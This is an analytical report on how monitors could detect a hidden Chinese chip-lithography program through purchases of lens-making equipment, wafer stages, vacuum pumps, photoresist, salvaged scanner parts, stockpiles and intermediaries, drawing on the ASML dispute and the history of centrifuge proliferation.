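U-Precision's wafer stage is probably already in prototypes that chipmakers are testing. Without overlay figures, it is too early to call it qualified.

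The published parts lists also treat the stage as one item and do not show who makes its sensors, bearings, motors or grating plates, so a stage from Beijing could still depend heavily on imports. Chinese optics has had the same problem. The China Project's *China's semiconductor industry can't quit German optics* reported in 2023 that Chinese optics firms relied on foreign supply chains. Knowing where the position sensors come from would help a monitor more than another report that the stage is Chinese.

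### What lens and stage makers still have to buy

Once lenses and stages are domestic, the remaining foreign orders come from the factories that make them. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| Purchase | Innocent buyers | Value as a tripwire |
|---|---|---|
| Precision polishing machines | Makers of telescopes, satellites and laser optics | Low to moderate |
| General coating machines | Makers of cameras, spectacles and lasers | Low |
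| Instruments that test whole lenses at 193 nm | Very few outside lithography | High |
| Large blanks of the purest fused silica and calcium fluoride | Makers of lasers and chip-inspection tools | Moderate to high |
| Ordinary interferometers and encoders | Makers of machine tools and many kinds of chip equipment | Low |
| Large, very accurate grating plates | Few outside scanners | High |
| Air bearings and linear motors | Factories of many kinds | Low |

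Buying polishing machines would not clearly point to lithography work, because CIOMP also builds telescopes and satellite cameras and has a legitimate reason to buy almost any machine that shapes precise optics. It probably owns many already, since the engineers who finished the 2017 lens must have had machines to polish, coat and measure it. An immersion lens needs better equipment, though, so upgrades might be visible.

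Instruments for testing complete lenses at 193 nanometres are more revealing, because few people need to measure a large lens at that wavelength to a fraction of a nanometre unless they make or repair scanners. But the customer may build the instrument itself. An optics research institute could do this, and would then buy only a laser, a camera and some smaller optics, all of which have many other uses. The customer may also make its own grating plates, though making one that is large and accurate enough is a considerable project.

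Stage components are the least promising category, because Chinese companies that make circuit-board printers, inspection machines and machine tools also buy motors, bearings and position sensors. A large order of vacuum-compatible sensors with sub-nanometre resolution might stand out, since it would suggest an EUV stage. But electron-beam inspection machines also work in a vacuum, so someone would still need to ask the buyer what the sensors were for.

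Glass is the best candidate for regular monitoring because a lens factory has to keep buying it. Corning of the United States and Heraeus of Germany have run long tests of how their fused silica and calcium fluoride hold up under laser light, as Bi and colleagues describe. A Chinese competitor could match the purity of their glass and still not know whether a lens would darken or warp after years of use. Commercial scanner makers will therefore be slow to change suppliers. A secret program planning to run its scanners for only two or three years could take the risk much earlier, and its orders for foreign glass would then stop while commercial makers kept buying it.

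## Vacuum pumps and photoresists

Every chip factory buys vacuum pumps and photoresist in quantity, so a secret scanner program can hide its orders among thousands of legitimate ones. Orders for pumps that move large volumes of hydrogen and for EUV photoresists are harder to hide, because an EUV scanner needs both and ordinary Chinese fabs have little use for either.

### Dry pumps and turbomolecular pumps

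Most pumps in a fab are dry pumps, which have no oil or other liquid in the space the gas passes through. The usual type is the Roots pump. Its lobed rotors turn in opposite directions without touching each other or the casing, and carry pockets of gas from the inlet to the outlet (赵, 2026, *中科仪(920186.BJ)*). Several stages in a row compress the gas until it can escape into the air. Chipmakers turned to dry pumps in the 1980s because corrosive gases and dust ruin pump oil. SKY, a pump maker in Shenyang, says in its 2025 listing prospectus that 11 of the 15 main steps in chipmaking need dry pumps.

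A turbomolecular pump reaches much lower pressures than a dry pump. Its angled blades spin tens of thousands of times a minute and knock gas molecules towards the outlet. This works only when the gas is so thin that molecules hit the blades more often than they hit each other, so a dry pump has to compress the gas the rest of the way to atmospheric pressure.

Hydrogen is difficult for a turbomolecular pump because its light molecules move fast enough to slip back between the blades. As a rough guide:

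compression ratio ≈ e^(c × blade speed × √molecular mass)

Here c depends on the pump's design. A nitrogen molecule is 14 times as heavy as a hydrogen molecule, so the exponent for hydrogen is smaller by a factor of √14, or about 3.7. A pump that compresses nitrogen by a factor of 100 million would compress hydrogen by a factor of only about 140. Dry pumps also work less well with hydrogen, which leaks back through the gaps around the rotors.

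### Why EUV scanners need so much pumping

An immersion scanner exposes wafers in air, through a film of water. It uses vacuum only for smaller jobs, such as holding the wafer flat and sucking up the water. An EUV scanner keeps the whole light path at low pressure but needs a steady flow of hydrogen to clean tin off its mirrors. The hydrogen also slows fast tin particles from the plasma, and it absorbs little EUV light. The pressure is roughly 100 pascals around the plasma, about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, and lower around the projection mirrors.

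Suppose a light source takes in 300 litres of hydrogen a minute, measured at atmospheric pressure. At a thousandth of that pressure, the same gas fills 300,000 litres, so the pumps have to remove 18,000 cubic metres an hour. The pumps that SKY recommends for the harshest chipmaking steps move up to 2,800 cubic metres an hour, according to 赵, so the source would need at least seven of the largest. Hydrogen burns in air at concentrations from 4 to 75 percent, so the pumps must not leak, and the operator has to dilute, burn or recycle the exhaust.

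### Pump makers in China

Edwards and two Japanese firms, Ebara and Kashiyama, supply most of the world's dry pumps for chipmaking. The largest Chinese supplier to fabs is SKY, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences controls through a 35 percent stake. The prospectus estimates that mainland fabs needed 52,100 dry pumps in 2024, worth 5.2 billion yuan. SKY's sales to chipmakers that year were 663 million yuan, about 13 percent of the market, up from about 11 percent in 2023.

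These shares are approximate, because the market estimate assumes that every pump costs 100,000 yuan and that a fab making 60,000 wafers a month needs 3,500 of them. Even if all other Chinese makers together sold as much as SKY, foreign firms would still have about three quarters of the market.

SKY now supplies its ordinary pumps in volume. SMIC began using them in quantity between 2016 and 2018, and by mid-2025 advanced production lines were using them for the cleanest steps and testing them for dirtier ones. SKY plans to add capacity for another 20,040 pumps a year. That capacity plus the 8,695 pumps it sold in 2024 would be more than half of what mainland fabs needed that year, although SKY also sells to solar cell makers.

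The quality of the pumps is less certain. SKY now describes its newest models as equal to Edwards' latest, but in earlier filings it conceded a small gap in lifetime and failure rate. In a reply to the Beijing Stock Exchange, SKY's auditor reports that free repairs fell from 6.2 percent of the pumps under warranty in 2024 to 4.0 percent in the first half of 2025. The auditor treats this as a sign of improvement, but the second figure covers only six months, and the same pace would produce a rate of 8 percent for the full year.

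Fabs usually test a new pump for about a year, and passing does not guarantee many orders. Hanbell, a Chinese pump maker that is strong in the solar industry, announced in 2019 that its pumps had passed tests at several large chip companies. In May 2025 it was still reporting only small-batch use in the chip industry.

Less information is available on turbomolecular pumps. DIResearch's *Global Molecular Pump for Semiconductor Equipment Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025) lists five Chinese firms among the major makers, alongside Pfeiffer, Shimadzu, Ebara and Edwards' owner, Atlas Copco. Being listed is not evidence that a firm's pumps can handle hydrogen. One of the five, Beijing Zhongke Instrument, is probably better known as KYKY, which is easy to confuse with SKY. TrendForce's *China's Chip Equipment Industry Rides 2025 IPO Wave to Boost Localization* (2025)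 names KYKY as the dry-pump maker that applied for a stock-market listing in June 2025, but the details match SKY.

### Can a pump order reveal a scanner?

Orders for ordinary dry pumps are almost useless for detecting a hidden fab. By SKY's rule of thumb, a fab making 1,000 wafers a month would need about 58 pumps, or 0.1 percent of what mainland fabs needed in 2024, and it could buy them all from Chinese firms.

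Hydrogen pumps are somewhat more distinctive. Factories that make LEDs, solar cells and some silicon wafers also use hydrogen, so a pump's ability to handle the gas is weak evidence of lithography by itself. An order for enough pumps to draw 18,000 cubic metres of nearly pure hydrogen an hour from one machine would be much more unusual. But the buyer could split that order among several suppliers, and each would receive a request for only two or three large pumps.

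The buyer might also avoid foreign pumps. Langdao's prototype EUV source reportedly runs on Chinese ones, though a source 40 times as powerful would be a harder test for them. Edwards can also make pumps in China, as the exchange noted in its questions to SKY, so even a foreign-brand pump may never appear in customs data. Tracking hydrogen pumps is therefore a weak way to detect undeclared machines, useful mainly if pump makers report unusual enquiries.

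Chinese stock-market filings offer another way to find buyers. SKY's 2024 list of its largest customers names the memory makers YMTC and CXMT, followed by two related chip companies in Shenzhen, Pengxinwei and Pengxinxu, which together bought goods worth 106 million yuan. In the 2025 list, letters replace four of the five names, so outsiders can no longer identify most of the largest buyers from it. The largest, "Customer B", spent 237 million yuan.

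### How a photoresist works

KrF, ArF and most EUV resists are chemically amplified, meaning a small amount of light sets off a much larger chemical change. They consist of a resin, a solvent, additives and a photoacid generator, which releases acid when light hits it.

The fab spreads the resist over a spinning wafer and bakes off most of the solvent. The scanner then projects the pattern, and acid forms wherever the light falls. The resin hardly changes until the fab bakes the wafer again, when the acid strips off the chemical groups that keep the resin from dissolving. The acid is a catalyst, so it isn't used up, and one molecule can strip off hundreds of groups. An alkaline developer then washes away the exposed resin.

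This amplification allows short exposures but blurs the pattern, because the acid drifts a few nanometres during the second bake. Resist makers add a base to neutralise acid that strays too far. They must balance sharpness, sensitivity and smooth edges, since improving one tends to worsen another.

The chemistry changes with the wavelength:

- **KrF** resists work with the 248-nanometre light of krypton fluoride lasers. Their resin is usually polyhydroxystyrene, whose carbon rings help it to survive etching.
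- **ArF** resists need a different resin because those rings absorb 193-nanometre light. Makers use acrylic resins with cage-shaped side groups.
- **Immersion ArF** resists must also repel water and keep their ingredients from leaking into it.
- **EUV** resists have to work with very few photons.

Each EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a 193-nanometre photon from an ArF laser, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons. If a tiny spot receives an average of 1,400 ArF photons, the random variation is about √1,400, or 37 photons, which is less than 3 percent. At the same dose, EUV light would deliver about 100 photons, with a variation of 10 percent. The larger variation makes the edges of the printed lines rougher. Some EUV resists contain metals, which absorb more of the light, while others use resins related to polyhydroxystyrene, the basis of KrF resists. A Chinese firm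 that has mastered KrF resist therefore already has some of the knowledge it needs for EUV.

### Who supplies the resist

Four Japanese companies (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm) hold over 70 percent of the world photoresist market, according to TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026). Only the first three mass-produce EUV resist. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) puts Japan's share of EUV resist at 95 percent and describes China as almost entirely dependent on Japan for ArF resist.

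| Resist | Wavelength | Share of Chinese demand met at home | Stage of the best Chinese products |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | 436 and 365 nm | 20% to over 60% | Volume |
| KrF | 248 nm | About 5% or less | Qualified |
| ArF, including immersion | 193 nm | Close to zero | Qualified, in small batches |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | Probably none | Laboratory |

The range for g-line and i-line, the oldest types, is wide because sources disagree. TrendForce gives over 20 percent, while a July 2026 commentary on the Taiwanese portal yam News gives over 60 percent without naming its source.

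The figures for KrF also seem to conflict, since TrendForce's March 2026 article puts China's share of both KrF and ArF below 1 percent, but that is probably a share of the world market. Liao's *Inside China's Semiconductor Materials Catch-Up* cites an estimate that mainland China buys about 28 percent of the world's chip materials. One percent of the world market would then be about 3.5 percent of Chinese demand, which is consistent with the table.

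Xuzhou B&C looks like the strongest Chinese candidate in the harder types. Its chairman told the *South China Morning Post* that its KrF and ArF resists had passed tests at leading foundries and were beginning to scale up, and that the company aimed to mass-produce several core materials for advanced chips within five years. Huawei's venture arm invested 300 million yuan in the company in 2021. Another supplier, Nata Opto-electronic Material, can make 50 tonnes of ArF resist a year. *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (Ma, 2026) reports that Nata's revenue from this resist passed 10 million yuan in 2024. That is about 0.1 percent of the roughly 8.6 billion yuan that Chinese chipmakers spend each year on resists of all types.

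These numbers make it hard to accept Li's conclusion in *China's photoresist push moves from lab wins to mass supply* that Chinese suppliers are moving from pilot tests to mass supply, at least for ArF. The government's goal of making 40 percent of the country's resist in 2026, up from about 10 percent in 2024, may still be achievable because it covers all types, including those that are easier to make.

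Liao explains that a resist has to match the scanner, the mask, the developer, the layer beneath it and the etching that follows. A fab that changes resist may have to adjust several of these, and one bad batch can ruin a lot of wafers. A hidden fab that makes a single chip design would have fewer recipes to adjust, and it could start with a Chinese resist instead of switching to one later.

Chinese resist makers may still need foreign ingredients. Xuzhou B&C makes its own resins and photoacid generators, and in 2012 it became JSR's only supplier outside Japan, so some Chinese ingredients are good enough for a leading producer. It is unclear how much the other firms import. Japanese companies sell ingredients as well as finished resist. Mitsubishi Chemical, for instance, makes a raw material called Lithomax. If Chinese firms replace Japanese resist but keep buying such ingredients, a monitor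 could track those purchases instead.

### Why shelf life matters

High-end resist keeps for only three to six months, according to TrendForce. A fab therefore cannot stockpile several years' supply, and a halt in deliveries soon disrupts its production. A pause in Shin-Etsu's deliveries in 2021 reportedly cut SMIC's efficiency by about 20 percent.

Because resist expires, a monitor gets repeated chances to notice a buyer. A program that ran for three years on resist with a six-month life would have to buy at least six times. If the monitor had an independent 10 percent chance (an invented figure) of noticing each order, the probability of noticing at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent. With a three-month life, the program would need 12 orders, and the probability would rise to 72 percent. The real probabilities would be lower, since a buyer who has found one safe route will probably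 keep using it.

The program could get around the limit by using expired resist and accepting more defects. It could also import the resin and photoacid generator as dry ingredients, which probably keep longer, and mix the resist itself.

### EUV orders and ArF orders

Ordinary fabs buy so much ArF resist that orders for one more immersion scanner would be easy to hide among theirs. An undeclared scanner that exposes 150 wafers an hour, runs half the time and uses 2 millilitres of resist per exposure would need about 1,300 litres a year, or roughly 1.3 tonnes. That amount would be undetectable in China's resist imports from Japan, which totalled 21,100 tonnes in the first five months of 2026, according to customs figures in the yam News commentary. The total probably includes cheaper resists for displays and circuit boards, because it is far too large for a chip-resist market worth 8.6 billion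 yuan a year.

The hidden scanner might not need Japanese resist. On paper, Nata's 50 tonnes would be enough for 38 such machines. Chinese ArF resist has a negligible share of the commercial market, but if its quality is adequate, there is already plenty for a secret program.

EUV resist has few innocent buyers in China. They include research laboratories and resist makers that want a sample to compare with their own product, and both need only small amounts. A customer that orders tens of litres every few months is probably printing wafers.

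The quantities are still very small. The 15-watt EUV scanner imagined earlier, which exposed 7.5 wafers an hour and ran half the time, would use only about 66 litres a year at 2 millilitres per exposure. Customs officers are unlikely to find an amount that fits in the boot of a car, so detection would depend on the seller's records. A single laboratory could also make that much, so a hidden program would need only one group of chemists with a working formula and would not have to wait for a Chinese EUV resist industry. China introduced its first standard for testing EUV resists in October 2025, which suggests that several groups are trying to develop them.

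### Trade measures between China and Japan

Relations between Japan and China worsened in November 2025, after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. Rumours soon spread that Japan was withholding photoresist. TrendForce reported claims that Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo had paused ArF shipments to some Chinese fabs, but Japan had announced no ban. Industry sources gave a more ordinary explanation, that Shin-Etsu was short of KrF capacity and had limited its sales to smaller customers.

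The yam News commentary claims that Japan added ArF and EUV resists to its export-control list in November 2025 and extended its reviews to 90 days, and that new ArF orders from China have since fallen almost to zero. It relies heavily on a Chinese social-media account and concedes that Japan has not expressly banned resist exports. The customs total it cites rose slightly and does not separate ArF from cheaper grades, so the total cannot confirm the fall. If Japan does license each sale, its officials see every legal order for EUV resist, which would help a monitor more than a ban would.

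On June 29, 2026, China banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to 20 Japanese organizations and put 20 more on a watch list, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026). In September it began requiring deposits of up to 99.2 percent on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). Fabs use this chemical to form thin films on wafers, and it is not an ingredient of resist. A similar charge on ArF resist would mainly hurt Chinese fabs, which have almost no alternative. But the dispute with Japan gives those fabs another reason to test Chinese resists, and it may make Beijing less willing to accept an agreement that relies on Japanese companies' sales records.

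### One purchase or many

A scanner builder buys its pumps before the machine works, so a pump order could give an early warning. Pumps offer few clues after that. They last about 8 to 15 years in fabs, according to SKY's auditor. Their performance declines after three to five years, and suppliers usually keep spares at the customer's site to replace failed pumps quickly. This maintenance creates records and brings technicians to the building, but Chinese firms can do it. SKY earned 19 million yuan in 2024 from repairing dry pumps that it had not sold, so a foreign pump in a hidden fab does not have to go back to its maker for repair.

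Resist orders begin with the first test exposures and continue for as long as the scanner prints chips. A program that bought all its pumps before an agreement took effect would place no more pump orders for a monitor to find, but it would need fresh resist within months. Until Chinese chemists can make a usable EUV resist, resist orders are among the best ways to detect a hidden EUV scanner. A monitor could cover nearly all of the world's EUV resist supply with the sales records of only three companies.

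## Parts that need no new export: used machines, stockpiles and intermediaries

A hidden scanner program can stop placing visible foreign orders long before Chinese firms can make the parts it needs. It can take parts out of machines already in China, use parts bought before the export rules began, or buy through another company.

Salvaging parts from used scanners leaves the least trace, because moving them within China creates no export record. The parts entered the country legally, inside a complete scanner that a chip factory bought, perhaps ten years earlier. But the supply is limited, and the parts may be worn or may not fit the new machine.

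Stockpiling means buying more than the program needs while the sale is still legal and unremarkable. It works for parts that keep for years, such as lenses, stages and pumps, but not for photoresist, which expires within months.

An intermediary, which may be a trading firm, a shell company or an ordinary fab, buys the part under its own name and passes it on. This at least creates a new transaction that a monitor could find, although the paperwork lists the intermediary instead of the final recipient.

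### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

China's secret EUV project in Shenzhen reportedly used both salvaged parts and intermediaries. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype scanner there early that year. After failing to match the size of ASML's machine, the team made its prototype many times larger to get more power, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor. The prototype had produced EUV light but not a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

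Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that it salvaged parts from older ASML machines. It also bought parts from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, and chains of intermediary companies sometimes hid who was buying. One of the two people and another source said the prototype contained export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports.

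The project also used old parts as models. About 100 recent graduates took apart components from EUV and DUV scanners and tried to reassemble them, while a camera at each desk filmed the work. Those who succeeded received a bonus. Engineers can learn how to make a new part from one too worn to install, and a single sample may be enough. A program may therefore buy a given part abroad only once, and a monitor could miss that purchase.

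The EUV components are the most puzzling detail. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so the older ASML machines there should all be DUV models. Those could supply electronics, sensors or wafer-handling parts, but their lenses are useless for EUV light. The EUV components probably came from abroad, perhaps as modules that a fab had replaced or as a supplier's surplus. If so, they crossed a border, and a customs office received a declaration for them, accurate or not. The limits of salvage may also help explain why optics are the prototype's main weakness.

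Later reports add little about the machine's progress. In July 2026, a Reuters story in The Straits Times still described it as years from production. That month, The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reported that most industry experts considered the 2028 target unrealistic and thought a fully functional machine could be a decade away, though they conceded that China was progressing faster than they had expected. Neither article mentions a working chip.

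Nearly all of this depends on unnamed sources, but it has some support. According to Asia Times, the *Global Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, attacked the Reuters report without disputing that a prototype was under development in Shenzhen. The March 2025 reports of a Huawei test machine in neighbouring Dongguan are also consistent with the Reuters account. According to Asia Times's summary of those reports, SMEE assembled the machine with optics from CIOMP, the Changchun institute that Reuters also named. The dates match too, so both accounts may describe the same project.

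### Who could have noticed the purchases

Reuters did not publish the paperwork behind the prototype's parts. The table gives the records that each kind of purchase would normally leave.

| How the part arrived | Likely record | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from an ASML scanner in China | Sale of the whole scanner, years earlier | ASML and the fab that owned it |
| Inside a used machine sold at auction | Listing and winning bid | Anyone for the listing; the auction platform for the bidder |
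| Made by an ASML supplier and resold | First invoice, with a serial number | The supplier and its first customer |
| Exported to an intermediary | Customs declaration in the intermediary's name | The seller and customs officials |

The auctions were the easiest to see. Reuters found them in listings on Alibaba Auction, where sellers in China had sold older ASML equipment as recently as October 2025. Its sources said that international banks also regularly auction used chipmaking equipment. A monitor could have followed these sales too, but would have needed the platform's help to identify the buyers.

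The Nikon and Canon parts are harder to trace. If they came out of old machines in China, Japanese officials had no new transaction to examine. If somebody exported them recently, a legal sale would presumably have needed a licence application naming the user. An application naming a secret EUV laboratory would have had little chance of approval, so old machines, false paperwork or an intermediary are all more likely explanations.

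For most of these routes, different companies in different countries hold the useful records. ASML may know that a fab retired a scanner, a resale platform may know who bought it, and a supplier may know the serial number of a module inside it. A monitor would need all three records to follow one part from the fab to a hidden scanner.

### The foreign scanners already in China

Salvage is a much bigger problem for immersion DUV than for EUV, because China already has so many immersion machines. The American Enterprise Institute puts the Chinese fleet at several hundred. Much of it is recent. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained sales data from the toolmakers, calculated China's share of the lithography systems that ASML sold each year, by number of machines:

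| Type of scanner | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All ASML lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024, so a 70 percent share means Chinese buyers took about 90. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that those 90 were worth $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $55 million to $80 million each. A state-backed program could afford to buy one just to take it apart, and doing so would remove only about 1 percent of the immersion scanners China added that year.

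Many of the 90 are NXT:1980i machines, which would be useful to a Chinese scanner builder because they belong to the same product family as the 2008 model to which observers compare China's own immersion scanner. The Netherlands restricted ASML's three best immersion models in late 2023, and Chinese orders for the two newest fell to zero. Orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

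Purchases have slowed since then. China accounted for 36 percent of ASML's sales by value in 2024 but 14 percent of its system sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce. But the machines already delivered will remain a source of parts for many years.

Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML's own engineers often do on site. These engineers could notice that a scanner has moved or that its lens is missing. The American Enterprise Institute wants Western governments to stop this servicing, and the proposed MATCH Act would restrict both servicing and spare parts.

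That would probably reduce China's chip output, but it would also make salvage harder to detect. ASML would no longer be able to monitor the installed scanners, and ordinary fabs would start stripping some scanners for parts to keep others running. An inspector who found a scanner without a lens could no longer treat the missing lens as a sign of a hidden program.

### How a stockpile can hide in ordinary orders

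The United States restricted chipmaking equipment in 2022, but the Netherlands did not extend its controls to more immersion scanners until September 2024. The American Enterprise Institute describes this as a two-year window in which Chinese firms could stockpile. Hawkins and Leonard report in *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool* that ASML also accelerated shipments before some of the Dutch rules took effect. The shipments were legal but frustrated the Biden administration.

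Those buyers wanted complete machines, and there is no public evidence of a similar stockpile of parts. But negotiations over an AI agreement could easily last two years, which would give a government that planned to cheat plenty of time to stockpile parts.

Suppose, for illustration, that China has 300 immersion scanners and each wears out two laser chambers a year. Its fabs then order about 600 chambers annually. A secret program running four scanners for five years needs 40. If it buys them over two years of negotiations, orders rise by 20 a year, or about 3 percent. Even without a hidden program, random failures would make the annual total vary by about √600, or 24 chambers, so the extra orders would be impossible to pick out of the totals.

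Counting the parts would work better than watching the orders. If suppliers sold 1,240 chambers over those two years and the fabs used 1,200, the fabs should still have 40 in stock. Baker's matching method would work here if every fab had to declare its spares on the first day of an agreement. After that, suppliers could deliver a new chamber only when the fab returned a worn one.

This would be difficult to apply to the past. Inspectors would need sales records from well before the agreement, and fabs could claim that they had scrapped the missing parts. It would also not cover stocks of Chinese-made parts unless the makers of those parts had to show inspectors their records too.

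### Buyers with the right name and the wrong owner

The House committee's data show how quickly purchases can move from one company to another. In 2023, 29 percent of the Chinese revenue of Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition tools, came from companies already under US restrictions. Another 10 percent came from companies that the United States would restrict later, by February 2025. A year later, the first figure had fallen to 7 percent and the second had risen to 52 percent.

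The committee suggests that the newer customers may have been taking over the role of the restricted ones. It does not accuse Lam of breaking any law, and some of these fabs may simply have been expanding. Still, a monitor with a fixed list of suspicious buyers would have stopped getting alerts while the equipment continued to arrive. Lam had the customers' names all along, but the US government lacked a timely judgement about which companies those customers were working with.

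Ownership records can help with that. An investment company controlled by the city of Shenzhen owns two of the newer customers, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, as well as SiCarrier, the toolmaker affiliated with the scanner builder Yuliangsheng. A fab in this group could buy a foreign scanner or spare parts for its own production line, then lend them to SiCarrier. The committee expects SiCarrier to learn from the foreign tools in these fabs, but gives no example of a part being transferred.

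In such a case, the export paperwork could be accurate on the day of the sale, because the fab exists, makes chips and has an ordinary use for the part. Checking the buyer's identity would not reveal the problem, so inspectors would have to return later to see whether the part was still there.

### The 2026 dispute over a missing EUV machine

US officials raised the possibility in 2026 that China had obtained a complete EUV scanner from ASML. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the concern with the company's leaders in meetings that began in April. Hawkins and Leonard reported the talks for Bloomberg on June 19.

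ASML responded by circulating a document in Washington. According to the document, 314 EUV machines were in operation worldwide, customers had taken another 26 out of service, and none of the 340 were in China. ASML also said that it automatically detects when a machine loses its connection or behaves abnormally, and that customers cannot move one without ASML's help.

Senior US officials then made a different allegation, telling Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped China special equipment for transporting EUV machines and components that could be used in them. They refused to show the evidence because of its sensitivity, and would not say whether they had any sign of a complete machine.

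ASML denied this as well, telling Shah, Dey and Peverieri (*ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*) that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told The Economist on July 2 that his government was not investigating. No supporting evidence had become public by then, though some people briefed on the claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". No finding published since seems to have settled the matter.

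A complete ASML EUV machine in China is very unlikely. Somebody would have had to move 180 tonnes of delicate equipment without ASML noticing, then keep it running without ASML's engineers. The allegation about components is more plausible, and it does not necessarily contradict ASML's denial, because a sensor or power supply could work in an EUV scanner without having been designed specially for one. The transport equipment is harder to reconcile with the denial, unless it also fits DUV machines. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times suggested that US officials had mistaken DUV equipment or EUV parts for a whole EUV system.

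ASML's statement also covers only its own shipments. Some industry experts told The Economist that EUV components might have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties, which would fit what Reuters' sources had said about the Shenzhen project six months earlier. Dutch licensing records might not show whether this happened, because only items that explicitly fall under the rules need a licence, according to what the foreign ministry told Shah and colleagues.

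The secrecy of the evidence would be a serious problem under an international agreement. An order for EUV transport equipment would be a very good trigger for an inspection, since hardly anyone in China has an innocent use for it. But other governments could not judge the evidence without seeing it, and they would have little reason to approve an inspection on one party's word.

### Registering machines but not their parts

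ASML's list of 340 machines is already a private register of EUV scanners, and it let the company answer clearly about whole machines. But the US officials doubted ASML's good faith, so a count kept by the company was unlikely to satisfy them. An international body could keep the list instead, and 340 machines are few enough for its inspectors to visit every one.

Even a perfect list of ASML's machines would not include the Shenzhen prototype, which reportedly contains ASML components. It also would not show which parts had been removed from the listed machines. According to The Economist, ASML knows where the 26 retired machines are, but it has not said publicly whether they are still complete. Working machines also produce used parts. If each of the 314 working machines needs a new collector mirror every year or two, fabs remove about 150 to 300 worn mirrors a year.

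A register could cover the few parts that are hardest to replace, since an EUV scanner has more than 100,000 parts, too many to register them all. For EUV scanners, it could list the projection mirrors. Each machine has six to eight, so the 340 scanners contain roughly 2,000 to 2,700. For immersion scanners, it could list one projection lens and one laser per machine. The owner would have to report when a listed part was removed, sold, repaired or destroyed, and inspectors could check serial numbers during maintenance.

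The House committee recommends a weaker measure, location tracking for exported chipmaking tools. A tracker on a scanner's frame would show if the whole machine moved, but not if someone removed its lens.

The American Enterprise Institute acknowledges that China could import a scanner in pieces, but recommends controlling complete tools first and components later, because assembling a scanner from parts is much slower and harder. That order makes sense for export controls, which aim to delay China. A scanner register, however, should include components from the start. Once every complete machine is registered, building from parts is one of the few ways left to get a scanner that inspectors don't know about, and parts removed from their machines before registration begins may be impossible to trace.

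## Whether detection must move from trade to people, buildings and chips

A hidden scanner program that makes its own parts, or takes them from machines already in China, leaves little for a trade monitor to find. This suggests an argument for changing what monitors watch:

- A hidden program will soon need few imports that anyone can trace.
- Trade data will then reveal little about it.
- Wherever its parts come from, the program must still hire specialists, occupy a building and produce chips.
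- Monitors should therefore move their effort from trade to people, buildings and chips.

Secret uranium enrichment is the closest historical test, because outsiders spent decades trying to catch it through purchases.

### Kemp's argument about centrifuges

A uranium bomb needs a high concentration of one isotope, uranium-235. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium, meaning it raises this concentration, by spinning uranium gas at very high speed inside a thin-walled cylinder called a rotor. Governments have tried to stop centrifuges from spreading by controlling exports of the materials and machines needed to make them.

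Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that export controls can no longer stop states from building centrifuges, because nearly every state can now make the basic 1960s design without foreign help or controlled goods. The design has stayed the same while ordinary factories have improved. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, drew on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research program is still hard, which seems to be why Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed.

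Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states built enrichment plants without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal resources, which may be a slightly different test.

These numbers show that a state can do without imports, but a state in a hurry may still buy from abroad. The independent builders included Italy and Sweden, which had strong industries and never made a bomb, while some of the programs that most worried other governments had foreign help. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes the technology spreading from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A scanner program under a deadline would face the same temptation to buy a working foreign lens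 instead of waiting years for a Chinese one.

Kemp's conclusion is also more pessimistic than the argument for a shift. Kemp thought a secret centrifuge program was enormously difficult to detect by any means, which does not imply that monitoring people or buildings would reveal what monitoring purchases had missed. Kemp wanted governments to address the reasons states seek weapons, but thought export controls would still slow some programs and keep the best centrifuges out of reach.

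### North Korea and the meaning of silence

In 2013 Kemp and Joshua Pollack, a proliferation consultant in Washington, presented evidence that North Korea was learning to make centrifuge parts at home. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. experts*, North Korea imported large amounts of centrifuge parts in the early 2000s, and in 2007 an American envoy said Washington had evidence that it had bought equipment used only for enrichment. Observers then saw few further imports, but in November 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a modern plant with 2,000 centrifuges. Pollack concluded that it could make the key parts by 2009 at the latest. He said that if North Korea no longer imported the parts, "we can't catch them in the act".

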